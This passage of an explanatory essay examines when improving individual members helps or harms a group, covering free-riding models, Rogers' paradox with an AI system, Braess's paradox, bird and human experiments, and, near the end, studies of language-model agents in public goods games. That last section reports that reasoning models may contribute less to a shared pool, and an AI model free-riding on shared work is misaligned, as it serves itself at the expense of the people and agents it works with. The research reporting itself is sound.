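A company can create the plateau itself. Suppose workers value every dollar equally, but the company pays a team bonus equal to their average output, up to a cap of 1. Then min(1, x) describes the bonus scheme rather than the workers' psychology. As in the two-worker example, raising ability from 1 to 1.2 lowers output from 2 to 1.8 and the workers' payoff from 0.80 to 0.75. If the company instead caps each worker's individual bonus, this is the case s = 1, where output can halve but the workers lose nothing.

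Suppose instead that there is a pass mark, and the two workers each get a bonus of 1 if their average output reaches 1, and nothing otherwise. From γ = 1 to γ = 4/3, they reach the mark only if both make the effort. Both making the effort is an equilibrium, but so is neither making it. At γ = 4/3, one worker's effort becomes enough. Each then makes the effort 80% of the time, and total output drops from 2.67 to 2.40. At γ = 2, they reach the mark without effort, and total output drops again, from 3.6 to 2. Their payoff stays at 0.80 until γ = 2, because between 4/3 and 2 a worker who makes the effort is certain of the bonus. It then rises to 1. With two workers, greater ability can therefore reduce output under a pass mark, but it doesn't cause a reversal in payoffs. With three, payoffs can dip, but only from 0.80 to 0.79.

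Real pay schemes have these features. *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015) describes a large American contact lens maker that paid its sales staff a salary plus a commission on sales between a quarterly quota and a ceiling. Rigoglioso (2011) quotes Nair as saying that people who had already made their quota might have reason to postpone further sales. After the firm dropped the quota in 2009, revenue rose by 9%. This supports the idea that people respond to flat stretches in a pay scheme, but the result isn't evidence of free-riding, because the commission depended on each seller's own sales. Some of the postponed sales may also have come in a quarter later.

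A study of US Navy recruiters, *Do Incentives Matter?* (Asch, 1990), bears more closely on ability. The recruiters worked under a scheme that included quotas and prizes. Most enlisted more people as they neared the date when they could win a prize, but those with higher past output, who were more likely to win, enlisted fewer. Recruiters also enlisted markedly fewer people just after winning. The stronger recruiters seem to have eased off once they felt safe. But the study compares stronger recruiters with weaker ones, not the same recruiters before and after they improved, and it doesn't show that the Navy would have enlisted more people with a less able team.

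## When does individual improvement help the group, do nothing or do harm?

Members free-ride in both of Vacus and Korman's games, but free-riding alone doesn't make individual improvement harm the group. A group can lose most of its potential to free-riding and still do better every time its members improve.

### Free-riding without a reversal

In a simple example, a team of four share their output equally. A member with ability a who makes effort e adds a × e to the output and bears a personal burden of e²/2, so each extra bit of effort adds more to the burden than the last.

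An extra unit of effort adds *a* to the team's output, but the member who makes it receives only a quarter of that. The marginal cost of effort *e* is *e*, so each member stops at *e* = *a*/4. Each then produces *a*²/4, and the team produces *a*². If the members instead maximised the team's output minus all their costs, each would continue until *e* = *a*, and the team would produce 4*a*².

| Ability (a) | Effort | Team output | Payoff per member | Efficient output | Efficient payoff |
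|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.88 | 16 | 2.00 |

The team loses three quarters of its potential output to free-riding at every level of ability, but doubling the members' ability still quadruples output. Output would only double if members kept to their old effort. They work harder because each unit of effort now earns them more. Nothing offsets this incentive, since what a member earns from an extra unit doesn't depend on how hard colleagues work.

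However, adding members to this team does not increase its total output. In a team of n, each member makes effort a/n and produces a²/n, so the total is a² for any team size. A designer would therefore do better to train the existing members than to recruit more of the same ability.

Training just one of the four also helps, although the others get most of the benefit. If one member's ability rises from 1 to 2, that member's effort doubles and team output rises from 1 to 1.75. The improved member's payoff rises from 0.22 to 0.31. Each of the other three members' payoffs rises to 0.41, because they share the extra output without working harder.

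Improvement can do harm only if it makes somebody's effort less worthwhile. This can happen when efforts are substitutes, meaning that one member's effort makes another's less worthwhile, rather than complements, which make each other more worthwhile. In the equal-sharing team, efforts are neither.

### Improving someone who contributes nothing

Economists have long studied free-riding through the private provision of public goods, in which people decide separately how much to contribute to something they all enjoy. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that a general model of this has exactly one equilibrium under very weak assumptions. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers a simpler version, in which people maintain a shared computer system. Each person's effort has a constant cost per unit, and reliability depends on the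 total effort. At equilibrium, the person with the highest benefit-to-cost ratio does all the work and everyone else free-rides.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben each value a total effort of X at 2√X. Each unit of effort lowers Ana's own payoff by 0.5 and Ben's by 1. One more unit is worth about 1/√X to each of them, so Ana is willing to work until X = 4, while Ben would stop at X = 1. Ana's work takes the total past 1, so Ben does nothing. The table shows what happens if Ben gets better at the job while Ana stays the same.

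| Ben's cost per unit | Who works | Total effort | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | Ana | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | Ben | 6.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | Ben | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Training Ben achieves nothing until he overtakes Ana. He then takes over the whole job, which helps the system but cuts his own payoff from 4 to about 2. He has to become twice as efficient as Ana to get back to 4. If he can see this coming, he has a reason to avoid the training. Improving Ana helps immediately. If her cost falls to 0.4 while Ben's stays at 1, the total rises to 6.25 and both of them gain.

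The advice changes in what Varian calls the weakest-link case, where the system is only as reliable as its least careful maintainer. This case has many equilibria, but in the best of them reliability depends on the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Training Ana would then achieve nothing, while training Ben would help until he caught up with her. A designer therefore needs to know how the members' efforts combine before deciding whom to improve.

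In Bergstrom and colleagues' general model, people also want to keep money for themselves, so several of them may contribute at once. A small transfer of wealth from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged, because the person who receives the money increases their contribution by exactly as much as the other person reduces theirs (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*).

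Extra wealth from outside raises total contributions to a public good, but often by very little. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, give an example in which each person would put half of any extra dollar into the public good if nobody else reacted. But the others respond by cutting their own contributions, so an extra dollar for one contributor raises the total by only 1/11 of a dollar when there are 10 contributors, and by 1/101 when there are 100. Nearly all of the dollar ends up as private spending spread across the group.

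Cornes and Hartley also find that when one contributor becomes more efficient, the total rises and everyone else gains, but the improved contributor may lose. In one of their examples, four people each have an income of 1, and a person's payoff is private spending multiplied by the amount of the public good. Three of them can provide a unit of the good at a cost of 1. As the fourth person's cost falls from 4/3 to 1/2, the total rises from 0.75 to 1. The other three people's payoffs rise from 0.56 to 1, while the fourth person's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

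Cornes and Hartley prove that if contributors are identical and all their costs fall equally, the total and everyone's payoff rise, so in this whole class of free-riding problems a general improvement can't make the group worse off. If the contributors differ, the total still rises when all costs fall by the same percentage, but one of them may end up worse off. Making people more alike isn't a remedy for free-riding, because free-riding is often worst among identical contributors, as Yildirim (2023) points out in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*.

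### Copying that spreads without helping

Individual improvement can also do nothing for the group when members become better at using what others have found out. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species in a changing environment. Some animals learn individually, by finding out for themselves which behaviour suits the current conditions. Others learn socially, by copying a random member of the previous generation. Copying takes less effort, but the information may be out of date.

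In the model, an animal has a basic fitness w, gains b if its behaviour suits the environment and loses b if it doesn't. Individual learners always get it right, at a cost of c × b. In each generation there is a probability u that the environment is disturbed, after which old information is worthless. If copying is free and a proportion p of the animals copy, the two kinds of learner have these fitnesses:

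- individual learners: w + b(1 − c)
- copiers: w + b(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u))

Let w = 1, b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.1. Individual learners then have a fitness of 1.5. The first copier has a fitness of 1.9, because almost everyone it might copy has recently checked the environment. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment, and fitness would fall to 1. Natural selection favours copying as long as copiers do better, so copying spreads until 8/9 of the animals do it. At that point copiers also have a fitness of 1.5, so the population's average fitness is the same as it was before copying appeared, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

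The population's average fitness rises at first, reaching about 1.66 when half the animals copy, but the gain disappears as copying spreads further. Anyone who measured the benefits of copying soon after it appeared would overestimate them.

Making individual learning easier helps the group in the long run, but making copying easier doesn't. Suppose that copying at first reduces the benefit of good information by 20%, and later doesn't reduce it at all. The proportion of copiers rises from 81% to 89%, but average fitness stays at 1.5. If the fitness lost through individual learning, c, then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, average fitness rises to 1.6 and the proportion of copiers falls to 83%. In the foraging game too, the outcome depended on whether the animals got better at the work that only producers do.

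In Rogers' model, individual learners are the producers and copiers are the scroungers. An individual learner's fitness doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and Vacus and Korman's theorem rules out a reversal in games of that kind. However, an improvement can still bring the group no benefit.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a model of this kind. The simulation has 1,000 people, and at each step the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing. People who learn for themselves succeed 62.7% of the time, after the model applies a penalty for learning. People can also copy another person or the AI system without this penalty. After each step, the AI system takes on the population's average knowledge, a simple stand-in for training on what people write.

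The population's understanding of the world settled at 0.58 on the researchers' scale, the same as when everyone had to learn alone. Making the AI system easier or more reliable to copy, compared with other people, did not change that level.

Collins and colleagues then blocked access to the AI system whenever people would do better by learning alone. People relied on it much less, but the average stayed the same. The average rose when people looked at the AI system's answer and worked the problem out themselves if the answer was wrong. This strategy helped less when the world changed quickly, and it assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer.

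The average also rose substantially when the AI system could learn about the world by itself successfully and with little effort, because it then brought in new knowledge. If it learned by itself often but badly, people who copied it uncritically ended up understanding less. So did people who lost some of their ability to learn each time they used it, even though they checked its answers. When they could also learn from other people, which took more effort but didn't reduce their ability, they switched to that, and the average stayed high.

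The researchers describe their model as highly simplistic. It treats the AI system's knowledge as just an average of what people know, which poorly describes systems that now prove new theorems. The model fits better for questions whose answers keep changing, so that someone has to go out and check them.

### When one success is enough

Unlike in the cases above, improving a member can reduce what the group achieves when members' efforts are close substitutes. Suppose two agents work on a task that succeeds if either of them does. Each agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if it makes an effort and 0.3 if it doesn't. Each gains 1 if the task succeeds and loses 0.08 if it makes an effort.

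An agent's effort matters only if the other agent fails. When both work, each agent's effort raises its own chance of success by 0.5, and the other agent fails with probability 0.2, so the effort is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. This is more than the effort costs, so both agents work. The task then succeeds 96% of the time, and each agent has a payoff of 0.88.

Now suppose the first agent improves and succeeds with probability 0.9 when it works. It fails only half as often as before, so the second agent's effort is worth only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the second agent stops. The first agent still has good reason to work, and the task now succeeds 93% of the time. The second agent's payoff rises to 0.93, but the improved agent's falls to 0.85.

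If the task succeeds only when both agents succeed, the same improvement has the opposite effect on the second agent. Its effort matters only when the first agent succeeds, which now happens more often.

| | Either agent is enough | Both must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the second agent's effort before | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Value of the second agent's effort after | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Chance of success before | 96% | 64% |
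| Chance of success after | 93% | 72% |

When the task requires both agents to succeed, both were already working before the improvement, so the stronger motive changes nothing. If effort cost 0.42, however, neither agent would work before the improvement, and the task would succeed only 9% of the time. Afterwards, each would gain by working if the other did, and the success rate could rise to 72%. But it could also stay at 9%, because neither agent gains by being the only one to work. Complementary efforts spread improvement through a group, but its members may still have to coordinate to benefit.

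When both agents in the either-or task improve, so that each one's chance of success with effort rises from 0.8 to 0.9, each wants to work only if the other doesn't. If both work with the same probability, as in an ESS, each works 94% of the time and the task succeeds 98% of the time. If they settle into fixed roles, with one working and the other not, the task succeeds 93% of the time. Whether the improvement helps depends on which equilibrium they reach. Two agents who keep working together could easily fall into roles, but agents who constantly change partners and can't coordinate are less likely to.

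A reversal can happen when both agents get better at succeeding without effort. The next table gives the ESS when the chance of success with effort is fixed at 0.8.

| Chance of success without effort | Probability of making the effort | Task succeeds | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 96% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 93% | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 91% | 0.91 |

This is much like the foraging game, where extra low-hanging fruit harmed the group. The agents can now do fairly well without trying, so extra effort stops being worthwhile before they perform well enough without it to make up for its loss. Once nobody is trying, any further improvement helps the group again.

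### What it costs to keep both agents working

So far, the value of success to each agent has been fixed. Someone who hires the agents could instead change what they earn. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan call this kind of problem combinatorial agency. In Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2014), *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, a principal hires a team but can see only whether the whole project succeeds, not who made an effort. One example is a computer network, in which the sender can tell whether a packet of data arrived but not how hard each router along the way tried to forward it. The principal promises each agent a payment if the project succeeds. To make an agent willing to work, the payment must be at least

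cost of effort ÷ the amount by which that agent's effort raises the chance of success.

A better partner makes an agent more expensive to motivate in the either-or task, but cheaper when both agents must succeed. In the either-or task, the payment the second agent needs rises from 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 to 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 when its partner improves. When both must succeed, the payment falls from 0.20 to 0.18.

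A principal may therefore do better by letting the second agent stop working, so a drop in output after an improvement is not always a mistake. Suppose success in the either-or task is worth 20 to the principal. Before the improvement, the best plan is to promise each agent 0.8, which leaves the principal 0.96 × (20 − 1.6), or about 17.7 on average. After the improvement, keeping both agents working would take payments of 0.67 and 1.6 and leave the principal 17.4. Promising 0.19 to the better agent and nothing to the other leaves 18.4. The chance of success falls from 96% to 93%, but the principal is better off because the payments fall by more than the value of the lost successes.

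*Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2009) shows that a principal can sometimes gain by asking agents to make less effort, even if the extra effort costs nothing. The payment formula suggests that this happens when one agent's free effort makes another's contribution less important, because the principal then has to pay the other agent more. Babaioff and colleagues prove that this can't happen with increasing returns to scale, as when both agents must succeed. It also can't happen if the principal can see who worked, since payments can then depend directly on effort.

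The ESS may also be a poor prediction of what agents do in the either-or task. An agent that works with some probability between 0 and 1 is, at equilibrium, indifferent between working and not working, so it has no reason to keep to that probability. Babaioff and colleagues point out that agents who take turns switching to their best response end up with fixed choices. Vacus and Korman have in mind a population that adjusts over time, for which a mixture is more plausible. Agents in a small, permanent team are more likely to settle into fixed roles, and calculations based on the mixture could then make an improvement look better or worse than it would be.

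### Harm from congestion

People's responses can also turn an improvement into a loss without free-riding. In Braess's paradox, the new road does harm through congestion. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other.

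The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes, and the whole journey takes 65 minutes. Then someone builds a shortcut that connects the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second and takes no time. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always quicker than a wide road. Everyone therefore takes both narrow roads, and the journey now takes 80 minutes. No driver can do better alone by leaving the shortcut, since a route with a wide road would take 85 minutes. If they all ignored the shortcut, each would save 15 minutes.

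The same shortcut can help, harm or make no difference, depending on the traffic:

| Drivers | Journey before the shortcut | Journey after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4,000 | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 10,000 | 95 minutes | 95 minutes |

With these roads, the shortcut helps when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and does harm between 3,000 and 9,000. Above 9,000, it has no effect because the narrow roads are so slow that nobody wants to use both.

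Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use a smaller example to show that testing an improvement on one individual can be misleading. Adding a road to their network cuts a lone traveller's travel time from 61 units to 31, but with six travellers it raises each one's travel time from 83 to 92. They apply the idea to computer networks, where each router may send data along the quickest path for its own traffic and so slow down everyone else's.

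The drivers do harm by using a road that others need, not by living off others' effort like the scroungers in Vacus and Korman's games. Making them work harder or rewarding them for their own output would therefore not help. A designer who sees performance fall after an upgrade has to find out whether the members are doing less work or getting in one another's way.

### Conditions and outcomes

The table sets out when each result occurs. In every row, members have had time to adjust to the improvement.

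| Condition | What improves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Members share output equally, and the value of one's effort doesn't depend on the others' | Anyone's ability | Output and payoffs rise, although free-riding wastes much of the potential |
| Total effort counts, and each member has a constant cost per unit | A member who isn't the cheapest contributor | Nothing changes until that member becomes the cheapest, then output rises but that member may lose |
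| The least effort counts | A member who isn't the weakest | Nothing changes |
| Producers' payoffs don't depend on scroungers | Scrounging, such as copying | Scrounging can spread with no lasting gain, but there is no reversal |
| Either member's success is enough | One member's success with effort | The other may stop working, and the group may succeed less often |
| Either member's success is enough | Both members' success without effort | Both may work less and end up worse off, a reversal |
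| Both members must succeed | One member's success with effort | The other has more reason to work, and the group succeeds more often if both do |
| Members slow one another down on shared routes | A new shortcut | Journeys get shorter in light traffic, longer in heavier traffic and stay the same in the heaviest |

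## Do animals and people respond to ability in this way?

Improving every member's ability can leave the group worse off only if members free-ride more as they improve, and lose more from the extra free-riding than they gain from the improvement. Vacus and Korman support this with proofs and simulations, not with tests on animals or people. Other researchers' experiments support parts of the mechanism by showing that birds and people shift between effort and free-riding as conditions change, and that more free-riding can leave the group with less. But no experiment appears to have shown a group ending up with less after every member became more able or food became more abundant.

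### Birds adjust how much they scrounge

Much of the animal evidence comes from the spice finch, a small seed-eating bird that feeds in flocks. In *A test of the producer-scrounger foraging game in captive flocks*, Giraldeau, Soos and Beauchamp (1994) varied the proportion of scroungers. As it rose, both scroungers and producers ate less, though the effect on producers was weaker. When scroungers were few, both kinds of bird ate equally well, and producers got 35.4% of their food patches by scrounging. This suggested that producers were adjusting their behaviour until searching and scrounging yielded the same amount of food.

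In a second experiment, the researchers made producing harder, and the finches produced less and scrounged more. In the foraging game, greater ability also makes producing less attractive compared with scrounging. But making producing harder is itself a disadvantage to the birds, so even if they ate less as a result, that wouldn't show an improvement leaving the group worse off.

In *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria*, Mottley and Giraldeau (2000) tested whether flocks settle at the mix of producers and scroungers that the classical game predicts. In their apparatus, a finch could look for food (produce) or watch for other birds' finds (scrounge), but not both at once. As scrounging became more common, a scrounger's feeding rate fell steadily, while a producer's fell only slightly or not at all. When birds were free to switch,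 the three flocks reached the predicted mix after five to eight days of testing.

A reversal can occur only if a producer's payoff depends on how many others scrounge, and here the producers' feeding rate stayed steady. In an apparatus like this one, making every bird more able could therefore do little harm, even if it led to much more scrounging. A reversal is more plausible in the flocks of the 1994 experiment, where scroungers reduced the producers' intake too.

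Birds seem to find the equilibrium by learning. Morand-Ferron and Giraldeau (2010), in *Learning behaviorally stable solutions to producer–scrounger games*, trained some flocks in conditions that favoured scrounging and others in conditions that didn't. They then gave all the flocks the same conditions, in two phases chosen so that the predicted level of scrounging would first fall and then rise. Birds from the first set of flocks kept scrounging more than the others, which would not have happened if all the birds had followed one fixed rule. Within each phase, the birds also became more efficient at scrounging.

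The lasting effect of the training suggests that the adjustment can be slow. A researcher who improved conditions for a flock and measured its intake straight away might see only the benefit, because the birds would not yet have changed their behaviour.

### More scrounging slows the search

Coolen (2002), in *Increasing foraging group size increases scrounger use and reduces searching efficiency*, measured what scrounging does to a flock's search for food. Coolen put 24 birds of the same species, also known as nutmeg mannikins, into four flocks. They fed from a board of small wells, some of which held seeds. Each flock went through three conditions:

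| Condition | Birds | Patches of food | Seeds per patch | Seeds per bird | Patches exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flock | 3 | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 92% |
| Large flock | 6 | 20 | 5 | 16.7 | 93% |
| Large flock, richer patches | 6 | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 97% |

The game predicts more scrounging in larger flocks and when patches are richer, and both predictions held. In both comparisons, the flock also found fewer patches per bird per minute, as expected if birds don't search while watching their neighbours.

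But the birds don't seem to have gone hungry. They spent about the same proportion of their time feeding in large flocks (20%) as in small ones (22%). The proportion rose from 20% to 27% with richer patches, though much of that rise came from four birds that got all their food by joining others. The flocks exploited more than 90% of the patches in every condition, so slower searching could delay their feeding but not reduce their food by much.

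The experiment shows that more scrounging can slow a group's production. But Coolen kept the number of seeds per bird constant, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when food becomes more plentiful.

### When there is more food

The closest thing to a test of abundance is an experiment on wild-caught starlings in an indoor aviary. In *Producer–scrounger foraging games in starlings*, Koops and Giraldeau (1996) increased the density of food clumps, and the starlings scrounged more. The classical formula for the proportion of producers, a/F + 1/G, has no term for the number of clumps, so it predicts no change. A rival model, in which birds also try to avoid an unpredictable food intake, predicts the increase. The starlings' behaviour fitted this model, because those that scrounged more had a steadier intake. The result shows that abundance can encourage scrounging, but not that the starlings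 ate less.

Other evidence points the opposite way. According to Dubois and Richard‐Dionne (2020), in *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding*, several experiments and simulations have found that animals tend to scrounge less when they come across food patches more often. Dubois and Richard‐Dionne explain this with a model in which several patches are open at once. The scroungers spread out over them, so each producer shares its find with fewer birds. The proportion of producers at equilibrium becomes

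P = a/F + k/G

where k is the average number of patches available at the same time. Take a flock of 20 in which a finder eats 2 of the 10 items in a patch before anyone else arrives. With one patch available at a time, 25% of the birds produce. With three, 35% do. If more food leads to more producing, it can't cause a reversal.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because neither result concerns the kind of food that does harm when it is added in Vacus and Korman's game. Somebody has to search for the extra clumps and patches, like the high-hanging fruit, whereas the harmful kind is food that scroungers can also find by themselves. Nobody appears to have tested for a reversal directly, which would require adding food that a bird can pick up while it watches the others, waiting for the flock to adjust, and measuring how much every bird eats.

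Studies of ability in birds mostly compare individuals. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, observed five subpopulations of wild great tits at a feeding task that the birds learned from one another. Within four weeks the birds had divided into producers and scroungers, and individuals kept their roles over three years. Slower learners were more likely to become scroungers, so faster learners tended to do more of the work. This is little evidence of what would happen if every bird learned faster.

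*Zebra finches in poor condition produce more and consume more food* describes what looks more like a reversal, in which finches in worse physical condition searched and ate more than the others. But this compares weaker birds with stronger ones, and a flock with every bird in good condition might still eat more than a flock with none.

### People who live off others' finds

In *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024) had 160 people search for coins in a virtual landscape, in groups of four. Players could see when someone else was digging and come over to share the find. Every landscape held 240 coins, in either 15 patches of 16 or 5 patches of 48. In half of the groups, people earned money according to their own coins, and in the other half, according to the group's total.

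When the coins were concentrated, people were more likely to join a patch where they had seen someone digging, by 48 percentage points with individual pay and 44 with group pay. In these landscapes, players who scrounged more collected more coins for themselves, but the group collected more when fewer players, on average, crowded onto the same patch. With individual pay, people collected about 8 fewer coins in concentrated landscapes than in spread-out ones, while with group pay they did equally well in both.

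The total was lower with five patches than with fifteen, more likely because of scrounging than because five patches are harder to find. Deffner and colleagues also recruited people to search alone, and these participants did about as well in either landscape. The results for group pay also support scrounging as the cause.

This evidence isn't conclusive. In concentrated landscapes, people with individual pay joined others only slightly more often than people with group pay, and the difference was uncertain. Group pay gave a clear advantage only to people who were playing a concentrated landscape for the second time in a row.

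Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the pattern Vacus and Korman describe. A change in the surroundings made scrounging more attractive to individuals, and the group got less. But the change did not improve the surroundings, since the number of coins available stayed the same.

### Do the ablest people hold back?

Besedeš, Deck and colleagues looked more directly at ability in *Free-Riding and Performance in Collaborative and Non-Collaborative Groups* (2012). They gave people 18 tasks that were like choosing an insurance plan. Each option paid $20 in some eventualities and nothing in others. Participants knew how likely each eventuality was, so they could find the best option by adding up the chances of the eventualities in which each one paid. This took more work with 12 options and 12 eventualities than with four of each.

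Some people worked alone, some in groups of three that talked face to face and made one joint decision, and the rest in groups of three that weren't allowed to talk. In the silent groups, each member chose separately, and the experimenters then drew one member at random, whose choice determined what all three earned.

In a silent group, a member's work therefore affected their pay only one time in three. If careful work raises the chance of winning $20 by 12 percentage points, it is worth $2.40 to someone working alone but 80 cents to a member of a silent group.

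People in silent groups found the best option in 67% of tasks, compared with 72% for people working alone. The gap widened as the tasks became more complex, to 47% against 65%. People who had scored highest on the cognitive reflection test, a short test of reasoning, free-rode the most, so being in a silent group mainly reduced the effort of its most capable members.

Psychologists use the term "social loafing" when people make less effort in a group because responsibility is spread among its members. Economists use "free-riding" for a deliberate choice, in which people weigh the effort against its benefit. Besedeš and colleagues argue that loafing should affect all tasks, or easy ones most, because they are less interesting. Free-riding should affect hard tasks most, because they take more effort for the same reward. The silent groups did significantly worse only on the harder tasks, which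 suggests free-riding.

Research on loafing does suggest one way that colleagues' ability could reduce a person's effort. Besedeš and colleagues cite work, including a 1993 review by Karau and Williams, for the idea that people's effort depends on how indispensable they are to the group's result. If so, a person may put in less effort when colleagues improve because the group needs that person less, as in the task where either agent's success is enough.

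In the silent groups, however, the experimenters drew one member's choice at random, so better colleagues didn't make anyone's own work less useful. Able people held back more than others in the experiment, but we can't infer from this that training all three members would have lowered the group's result. Besedeš and colleagues compared people who already differed in ability and didn't train anyone.

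The groups that talked found the best option in 87% of tasks, about as often as their best member would have alone. Free-riding no longer seemed to hurt them. But they differed from the silent groups in several ways: the members could see one another working, shared a single answer booklet, and made every decision jointly. It is unclear which of these mattered most.

Another experiment also found that free-riders can have more to offer than willing contributors. *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues, 2023) treated shared information as a public good. In an online game, people travelled between virtual islands on nine types of ferry and collected coins on the islands. Faster ferries left more time to collect coins, which players could exchange for real money. After each trip, players could rate the ferry for everyone's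 benefit, or skip the rating and still use the ratings others had posted.

Players rated 35% of their trips when they got nothing for it, and 70% when they received a small bonus for each rating, accurate or not. The players who responded to the bonus also gave more accurate ratings, which accounted for 44% of the variation in the ferries' actual speed, compared with 20% for players whose behaviour the bonus didn't change. One reason may be that free-riders tended to give lower ratings, which was associated with greater accuracy.

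Tchernichovski and colleagues used the players' real ratings to simulate someone who relied on them to choose ferries. With the bonus, the simulated player needed about 80 rounds to get halfway to working out which ferries were faster. Without it, the player needed more than 500. A group that depends on volunteers may therefore miss its best information. But the researchers changed what people earned by contributing, not how well they could judge a ferry.

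### Teams of very able people

The best-known claim that able people make bad teams comes from business games at what is now Henley Business School, in England. In the 1960s, the management researcher Meredith Belbin formed teams of unusually capable people and named them after the Apollo space programme. *Dream Teams and the Apollo Effect* (Gershkov and Schweinzer, 2017) reports that only 3 of 25 Apollo teams won their contest. Their most common finish was sixth out of eight.

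The games give no sign that ability helped, but they don't show that it did harm. If all eight teams in a contest were equally good, 25 Apollo teams would win about three times. The exact positions of 12 of the teams are unknown. Gershkov and Schweinzer calculate that if these were spread evenly over the places not accounted for, the Apollo teams came 4.6th on average, compared with an average place of 4.5 among eight teams.

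Belbin's explanation was that the members spent much of their time in fruitless debate, which isn't free-riding either. Each tried to win the others over and was good at finding flaws in their proposals.

Gershkov and Schweinzer's own explanation is a mathematical model in which someone chooses a leader for the team and sometimes picks the wrong person. Mistakes are more likely when the members' skills are more alike. In one version, a two-person team's output is the square of its leader's skill, and each member's chance of being chosen is proportional to the square of their skill.

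Suppose one team has members with skills of 10 and 1. The stronger member leads 99% of the time, and the team's average output is 99.0. A second team has members with skills of 10.5 and 5. Both are more able than their counterparts, but the weaker member leads 18% of the time, and average output is 94.5. Most of the harm comes from improving the weaker member, who becomes easier to mistake for the stronger one.

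Gershkov and Schweinzer prove that more skill can lower a team's output whenever the choice of leader is prone to this kind of error. They distinguish this effect from free-riding. Members of their teams choose how hard to work and share what they produce, so they can free-ride, but more skill would never lower output if the best person always led.

Collet, Morford and colleagues (2023) review how animal groups improve with practice in *Mechanisms of collective learning*, and note that members who do well alone may perform poorly together. In one simulation they describe, pairs of neural networks learned to navigate, and each pair travelled in the average of its members' two directions. Most pairs learned to go the right way, but with one member erring clockwise and the other anticlockwise by almost the same amount. If each was wrong by 20 degrees, correcting only one would put the pair 10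 degrees off course until the other adjusted.

Real ant colonies are a simpler case, in which better members do help the group. When researchers repeatedly destroyed their nests, the colonies got faster at moving to new ones, mainly because individual scouts became better at exploring.

In another model, Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (*Problem Solving*, 2020) found that "collective intelligence" on simple tasks falls as the members' intelligence rises. But they define collective intelligence as the group's success rate minus that of its average member. In their simulation, a task covers several topics. A person succeeds by knowing enough about every topic, and a group succeeds if, for each topic, at least one member knows enough. The table applies their formulas to groups of five and tasks with ten topics.

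| Task | Members' knowledge | Average member succeeds | Group succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Lower | 74% | 100% | 26 points |
| Easy | Higher | 86% | 100% | 14 points |
| Hard | Lower | Almost never | 5% | 5 points |
| Hard | Higher | Almost never | 62% | 62 points |

On the easy task, the group's advantage shrinks because its members can now succeed alone more often. The group itself can't do worse in this model, because it always uses its best member's knowledge of each topic and nobody has to decide whether to make an effort.

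Carletti and colleagues built the model to reconcile two sets of experiments on real groups. Woolley and colleagues (2010) found only a weak correlation (0.18) between a group's performance and its members' average intelligence. Bates and Gupta (2017) found the two so closely related that they couldn't distinguish a group's collective intelligence from its members' IQ. The results differ on how much clever members help, but clever members didn't make the group worse in either set of experiments.

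## Do more capable AI models contribute less to shared work?

Researchers can make every AI agent in a group more capable by replacing the model behind it, but they can't easily do the same for people or birds. Several teams have done roughly this with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. A language model given the written rules of a game can reply with a move.

The experiments below don't change the models' weights, the numbers set during training. An agent can react to earlier rounds because its prompt includes a record of them, but it carries nothing over to the next game. The results therefore show how a model behaves in a given situation, not how a group would eventually behave if its members learned or if someone kept only the most successful ones.

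"Capable" also means something different here from ability in Vacus and Korman's games, where greater ability raises what members produce. Here, a more capable model is one that reasons better or scores higher on general tests. In most of these experiments, a contribution is worth the same whichever model makes it, and the experiments test whether a more capable model chooses to contribute less.

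### Reasoning models in public goods games

The best-known evidence concerns reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens of play money and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven agents share a pool, each token contributed adds 1.6 tokens to the group's total, but the agent that gave it gets back only 0.23 of a token.

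In each round, agents also chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. The prompt described the rules but didn't give the agents a goal.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Payoff per round |
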